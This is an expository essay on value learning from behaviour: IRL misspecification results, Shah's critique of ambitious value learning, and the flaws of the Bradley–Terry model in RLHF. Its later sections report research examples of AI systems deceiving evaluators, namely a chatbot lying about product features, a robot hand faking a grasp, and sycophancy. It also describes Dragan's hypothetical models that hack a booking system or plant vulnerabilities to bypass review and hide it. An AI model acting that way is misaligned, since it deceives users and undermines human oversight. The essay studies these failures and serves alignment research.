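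Log-concavity roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it does not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a 3×3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They then tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. In three simulated 8×4 grids, a person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Her moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The learner assumed softmax rationality and inferred the value of the goal. Small errors in its model led to small errors in the inferred value. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the location of the landing pad from simulated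 players who misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more of the human policy it contained, the more accurately the learner located the landing pad. This is encouraging, but the model improved only because the researchers mixed in the policy they were treating as true. A psychologist who improves a model in some respects may leave it wrong in others, and the experiment did not test such models.

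Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion in two papers. They suppose that a person's behaviour comes from one behavioural model, g, while the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner infers some reward function that would produce the observed policy under f. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they call f robust to g if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent under the weaker of their two standards if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter if they rank all policies in the same order.

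Under the weaker standard, softmax is robust whenever the person takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability, whatever the pattern of her other mistakes. Alice's procrastination violates this condition because she usually picks the worse option. Under the stricter standard, softmax is robust only to a wrong value of α. The assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any error under either standard.

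None of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would still give similar results, but their definition could not distinguish a small error from a large one. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measures the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are roughly unrelated. They call an assumed model f ε-robust to the true model g if the reward function inferred with f is always within ε of the true one. Among other technical conditions, the inferred reward function must also stay within ε when f is the correct model.

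For a wide class of behavioural models, including softmax, they prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, rules out robustness for every ε below 0.5, unless actions in the environment make no difference to what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

An example based on one of Evans and Steinhardt's, with invented numbers, shows how a model can predict someone's behaviour but get her values wrong. A woman can walk straight to her office or stop at a café on the way. Going to the café is worth 1 to her, and everything else is worth 0. She discounts each later step by a factor of 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. In an alternative reward function, going to the café is worth 901 and walking on to the office from there is worth −1,000. With the observer's factor, the detour is then worth 901 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 1, so both reward functions fit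 her behaviour perfectly. But with her real factor, the detour is worth 901 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −9 under the alternative. An assistant that combined the alternative rewards with the correct factor would steer her away from the café she likes. If the two factors were even closer, larger rewards would produce the same reversal.

Skalse and Abate make three objections to the work of Hong and colleagues. First, the distance between reward functions can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves a reward function a long way without changing which policies it favours, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but favour opposite policies. Second, Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems do not have. Third, they do not establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds.

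Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They set identifiability aside as a separate issue and warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

The café example also shows why the two sets of theorems do not contradict each other. The observer can move gradually from the true rewards to the alternative ones, adding 0.90 at the café for every 1 he subtracts afterwards, and his model will keep predicting the same behaviour. The log-probability of each action does not change along this path, so c is zero and the guarantee does not apply. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, the only unknown was the position of the pad, and moving the pad changes how a good player steers.

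Skalse and Abate also ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, so a single unusual pair of reward functions can violate it. They note that a learner might regain robustness if it considered only a limited set of likely reward functions that included the true one. Such a set is easy to choose when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but for human values, someone would first have to know enough about them to rule out the misleading reward functions without ruling out the true one.

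## What happened to the plan of learning values from behaviour

In November 2018 Rohin Shah republished Steinhardt and Evans's post in *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. The first part of the sequence is about ambitious value learning, the plan to infer from human behaviour a single reward function that a very capable AI system could safely maximise. In *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), which announced a Cambridge reading group on the sequence, Garriga Alonso called this plan the "traditional" AI safety research agenda. Shah used their post as one step in an argument that the plan would be very hard to carry out.

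### Shah's case against ambitious value learning

A system that only imitates people does not need to know what they value. But Shah expected economic pressure to push developers to build systems that outperform people, probably by unsafe methods if no safe ones could do it. To outperform the people it learns from, a system has to know which of their actions are mistakes.

The sequence's case begins with *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano imagines unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to work out roughly what she wants, and he considers it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of her would only allow a system to copy her. To improve on her, the system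 also needs a model of her mistakes so that it can tell which parts of her behaviour to discard, and making its predictions more accurate doesn't help with this. Christiano doubts that writing a model of mistakes by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

The next post presents Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a learner cannot infer both a person's mistakes and their reward function without further assumptions. A developer might respond by writing down a specific model of human biases and improving it as failures appear. Shah placed Steinhardt's companion post here because any such model would be incomplete and therefore misspecified. The post Steinhardt wrote with Evans follows, and extends the problem from biases to people's options, knowledge and plans.

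Shah did not conclude that the plan was impossible. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), he listed several ways to rescue it, without judging how likely they were to work:

- Assume a model of people's mistakes, or learn one under weaker assumptions, and hope that it is accurate enough.
- Study how the brain produces decisions, since two planners that lead to the same behaviour may differ inside.
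- Assume some link between behaviour and preferences, for example that regret is bad or that people's words and actions mostly agree.
- Ask people how they would like to live while they work out their values, then learn from the lives they would choose.
- Accept a slightly wrong reward function but maximise it less aggressively.

The last route includes the quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from those ranked highest. Suppose it ranks 1,000 plans and picks from the best 100. If one plan ranks first only because of an error in the reward function, the quantilizer will choose it one time in 100, whereas a maximiser would choose it every time. The protection is weaker if many of the plans exploit the error.

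Shah also discussed systems that stay uncertain about the reward function, because he suspected that many readers would associate uncertainty with value learning. He argued that uncertainty does not solve the problem. Once the system has learned all it can, it will average the remaining reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and maximise the result, which is again a single function. Suppose an assistant has learned all it can about Bob, the smoker, and is 70% sure that he values smoking. If a cigarette is worth +1 to him if he does and −1 if he does not, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant therefore offers him cigarettes, which is a mistake if he does not value smoking. Shah thought uncertainty was useful for other reasons, and added that most researchers did not regard it as a solution to this problem.

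When he ended the sequence in February 2019, Shah questioned whether designers needed such a reward function at all. The usual argument is that people could exploit any system that did not maximise some utility function, so a superintelligent system must maximise one, and designers can only influence which one. Shah replied that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so the argument can't be used to predict how a real system will behave. He still thought people would probably build systems that pursue goals, but they could choose not to. They might instead build a system that tries to do what its users want and accepts correction, one that follows human norms while it carries out a task, or a set of limited services that keep each other in check. Systems could also learn what people want in one domain at a time.

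Shah thought that any of these designs would need continual data about people to stay on course, and that the system would have to make assumptions about how to interpret those data. He therefore recommended asking what every alignment proposal assumes about human feedback. He described his claims as impressions and expected many researchers to disagree with how strongly he put them. According to the introduction to his later talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, he was working on ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions.

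### How much the case owes to the post

The republication and the citations by Freedman, Shah and Dragan and by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues are direct evidence of the post's influence. But the central argument came from elsewhere. Steinhardt and Evans credit Christiano with many similar points, and he commented on parts of their draft. His version is more general because it assumes the observer has unlimited data.

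Steinhardt and Evans added a discussion of errors that come from real data, such as false beliefs and short records, and a simulation in which an observer becomes confident of something false about Alice. Shah uses their post mainly to rule out writing the model of biases by hand. His later case against needing a reward function draws on separate posts about goal-directed behaviour. Christiano, like Steinhardt and Evans, was sympathetic to the approach he criticised. He called it "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem" and thought it could work for driving between two points, though probably not for designing a city.

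The companion post separately influenced John Wentworth, who argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the problem is worse than Steinhardt had described. Steinhardt was concerned with latent variables in the observer's model. Wentworth pointed out that people's values also depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, which designers cannot choose. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that adopts that person's model will predict the world badly, but a better model will contain nothing that corresponds to ghosts.

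Wentworth's argument applies even to a perfectly rational person. Her behaviour depends only on her estimates, so it cannot show how much she cares about people her choices will never affect. If she ranks pictures of possible worlds for a system, she may miss a genocide that the pictures do not show, and the system may learn that she only wants genocides kept out of the news. Wentworth accepts that many concepts, such as trees, correspond to patterns in the world that a very different mind could recognise. The difficulty is therefore greatest for values that rest on a mistaken picture of the world. A medieval patient who wanted her humours balanced probably wanted to be well, but a doctor who interprets her wish that way is assuming something about her values.

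### The behavioural model inside RLHF

Developers of language models turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the model trains on a reward learned from their judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Evaluators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a number that accounts for these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high numbers. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

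P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the softmax formula from IRL with two options and α = 1. As Liu and colleagues note, the choices can reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

RLHF avoids some of the difficulties in Steinhardt and Evans's post. The evaluator sees both options, and nobody has to identify her actions from a video. But the formula has no term for what she knows. Suppose one answer is confident and false and the other is cautious and true. If 60% of evaluators prefer the false one because they cannot check it, the reward model will rate it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Adding more evaluators of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't correct it.

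The formula also assumes that all the choices come from one reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people violate this assumption: their preferences can be circular, and different evaluators want different things. Disagreement between evaluators can look like circular preferences. If a third of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward, although every evaluator has a clear favourite. Identifying the hidden groups requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices.

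Even a slight bias in evaluators' judgements can matter once a language model trains on them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers evaluators whose condition while working pushes their judgements in one direction. In its hypothetical example, this raises the probability of choosing one answer over another from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the choices exactly will then rate that answer 0.12 higher than the other. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with strength τ, for departing from the original model, and the best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(reward difference/τ). At τ = 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of 11, so two answers that were equally likely before training become 92% and 8% likely.

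*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses evaluators who prefer answers that agree with the user over answers that are true. In an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a very flexible reward model, the direction of this bias determines the direction of the error in the learned reward. Including prompts from both sides of a debate does not remove the bias, since evaluators can favour agreement with the user on either side.

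In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when evaluators judge advice before they see its consequences. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated shopper about three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, but the shopper had to ask about them. Her true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that failed her requirement. If the product met her requirement, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the evaluator and compared pairs of conversations. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, 1,000 validation comparisons and 1,200 test cases.

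When the evaluator gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one case the chatbot falsely told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the products had that resolution. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, utility rose and ended positive, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions was 8K. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern for restaurant recommendations and course advice. Because a language model gave the training feedback, these results show how misinformed approval can corrupt a chatbot but not how often real evaluators would be misled. In a separate online study, people got better results from the chatbots trained with hindsight than from the others, and were more satisfied with them.

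Studies of human evaluators do not always find the bias that was suspected. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated annotations showed only a weak tendency to save effort by reporting too few errors. Seeing three errors at the start did not give them a strong, lasting impression of the AI system's accuracy. They corrected annotations rather than ranking answers, so the results may not apply to RLHF. But the results do suggest that a designer who corrects for a plausible bias without measuring it could introduce a new error.

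A possible remedy is to model what evaluators believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. With a model of the evaluators' beliefs, the learner could attribute their approval to grasping. Reddy and colleagues took a version of this approach to false beliefs in IRL, and both depend on modelling those beliefs correctly. Replacing human evaluators with language models does not avoid the problem, since *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) finds that treating biased judges' feedback as human feedback can move the learned reward away from what people want.

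### Dragan's change of mind

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who co-wrote several of the papers described above, had different concerns by 2024, when she was working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled fearing in about 2015 that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards, because it would have no information that people cared about it. By 2024 she could describe the scene to Gemini, Google's language model, and it would interpret the instruction as excluding the house of cards.

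Dragan now expects capable models to know that people would disapprove of a harmful action. She worries that developers cannot extract this knowledge and make it the training target. They instead use a reward learned from human feedback, which is often wrong. For example, a user asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves. Dragan also cites research on tasks with known reward functions, in which RLHF made a model look better to human evaluators while its real performance got worse.

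Feedback can also fail because it covers too few situations. A harmful feature may never appear in training, so the reward model doesn't learn to penalise it. Other features are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. If a little persuasion helps people learn, the reward model may assign ever higher reward to more persuasion.

Dragan's main example is a model that writes software. Evaluators approve code that seems good enough to deploy, but they miss subtle faults, so the reward model learns to reward deployed code rather than code that does what people want. Later the developers trust the model to run experiments with less supervision. Its best way to get more code deployed may then be to insert a vulnerability that lets it bypass human review. If it knows that people would object, it also has a reason to hide its actions. A model that thought people wanted endless code would not hide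 its actions, and people would have many chances to correct it.

Developers could ask the model what people want and train on its answer. Dragan considers this very promising but finds the answers unreliable. She asked a model whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy if improving their lives were too hard. It answered yes when she asked only for yes or no, but when she also asked for an explanation, it answered no, because the happiness would be fake.

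Dragan said in 2024 that wrong rewards were not yet causing great harm, because models could not do very consequential things or pursue goals well in unfamiliar situations. She expected the risk to grow as models became able to plan. She recommends keeping a full probability distribution over reward functions, which would stop a system from concluding that a lot of something is good because a little is. But she agrees with Shah about the limits of uncertainty: "If your feedback is systematically biased you'll infer very bad, wrong things anyways."

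If Dragan is right about what models have learned, one of Steinhardt and Evans's worries has become much less serious. They thought people could use their experience with addiction to tell whether Bob values smoking, but that this kind of insight would be hard to turn into formal assumptions. A language model can pick up much of what people have written about addiction and procrastination without anyone formalising it, so it does not have to infer from nine days of Alice's behaviour that people often put off things they care about.

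The worry about wrong inferences remains wherever developers train on feedback. In one of Dragan's examples, which she credits to a colleague and his collaborators, a person who would like to be free of an addiction may still approve of answers that feed it. The example is close to the case of Bob. This does not show that the post influenced her, although the paper she wrote with Freedman and Shah cites it. Dragan also said she had no idea which human values models know about and which they don't. What people say counts as behaviour in Shah's sequence, so a system that learns values from text still needs an assumption about when people are right about what they want.

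### Current work on learning values

Research on inferring values from behaviour continues. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still aims for an AI system to learn from a person's behaviour how much she values each outcome, and treats the large number of value functions that fit her behaviour as a central problem. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks which errors would persist even if RLHF or IRL ran forever, on the grounds that reward functions are "not directly observable in any type of data".

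Other researchers present assistance games, which develop the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, as an alternative to RLHF. In these games, the assistant has to infer the user's goal while they work together. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this removes RLHF's incentives for deception, and applies it to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant can work out the shape of a roof from the user's first moves and finish it while she builds another part of the house. It performed better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and people who used it needed significantly fewer actions to finish building. This is strong evidence that the method can handle so many possible goals. It is weaker evidence that the method can learn human values, since a mistake about values can be harder to notice than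 a misplaced wall.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, change the behavioural model itself. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from her laptop but give little attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary softmax learner might conclude that she doesn't mind it coming close. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot detects which features she taught inconsistently and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks her to choose between two movements that differ in those features, and tells her what to focus on. Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies each feature's contribution by a measure of her attention to it, so a feature she ignores has no effect on her predicted choice.

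In simulations with a seven-jointed robot arm and 10 initial demonstrations, starting from this corrected estimate beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated teachers followed the same model of attention that the robot assumed, so the simulations did not test what happens when that model is wrong. In Merker and colleagues' study with real users, the corrected estimate and the explanations each significantly improved the robot's inferences.

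In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combine four kinds of feedback, each with its own behavioural model. They use softmax choice for demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. For ratings, they assume a person has thresholds between one score and the next. For interventions, they assume a person is more likely to stop a system the further its actions fall short of the best available. In simulated tasks, the combined method recovered rewards better than methods that used a single kind of feedback, and its policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

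The method also can show whether the different kinds of feedback are consistent, which could help expose a bias that affects only some of them. For example, Alice's demonstrations suggest that she does not care about her paper, but she might still rate a finished paper highly. A bias that affects every kind of feedback would be harder to find. If Bob smokes, rates his cigarettes highly and never stops an assistant from handing him another, all four models will indicate that he values smoking.
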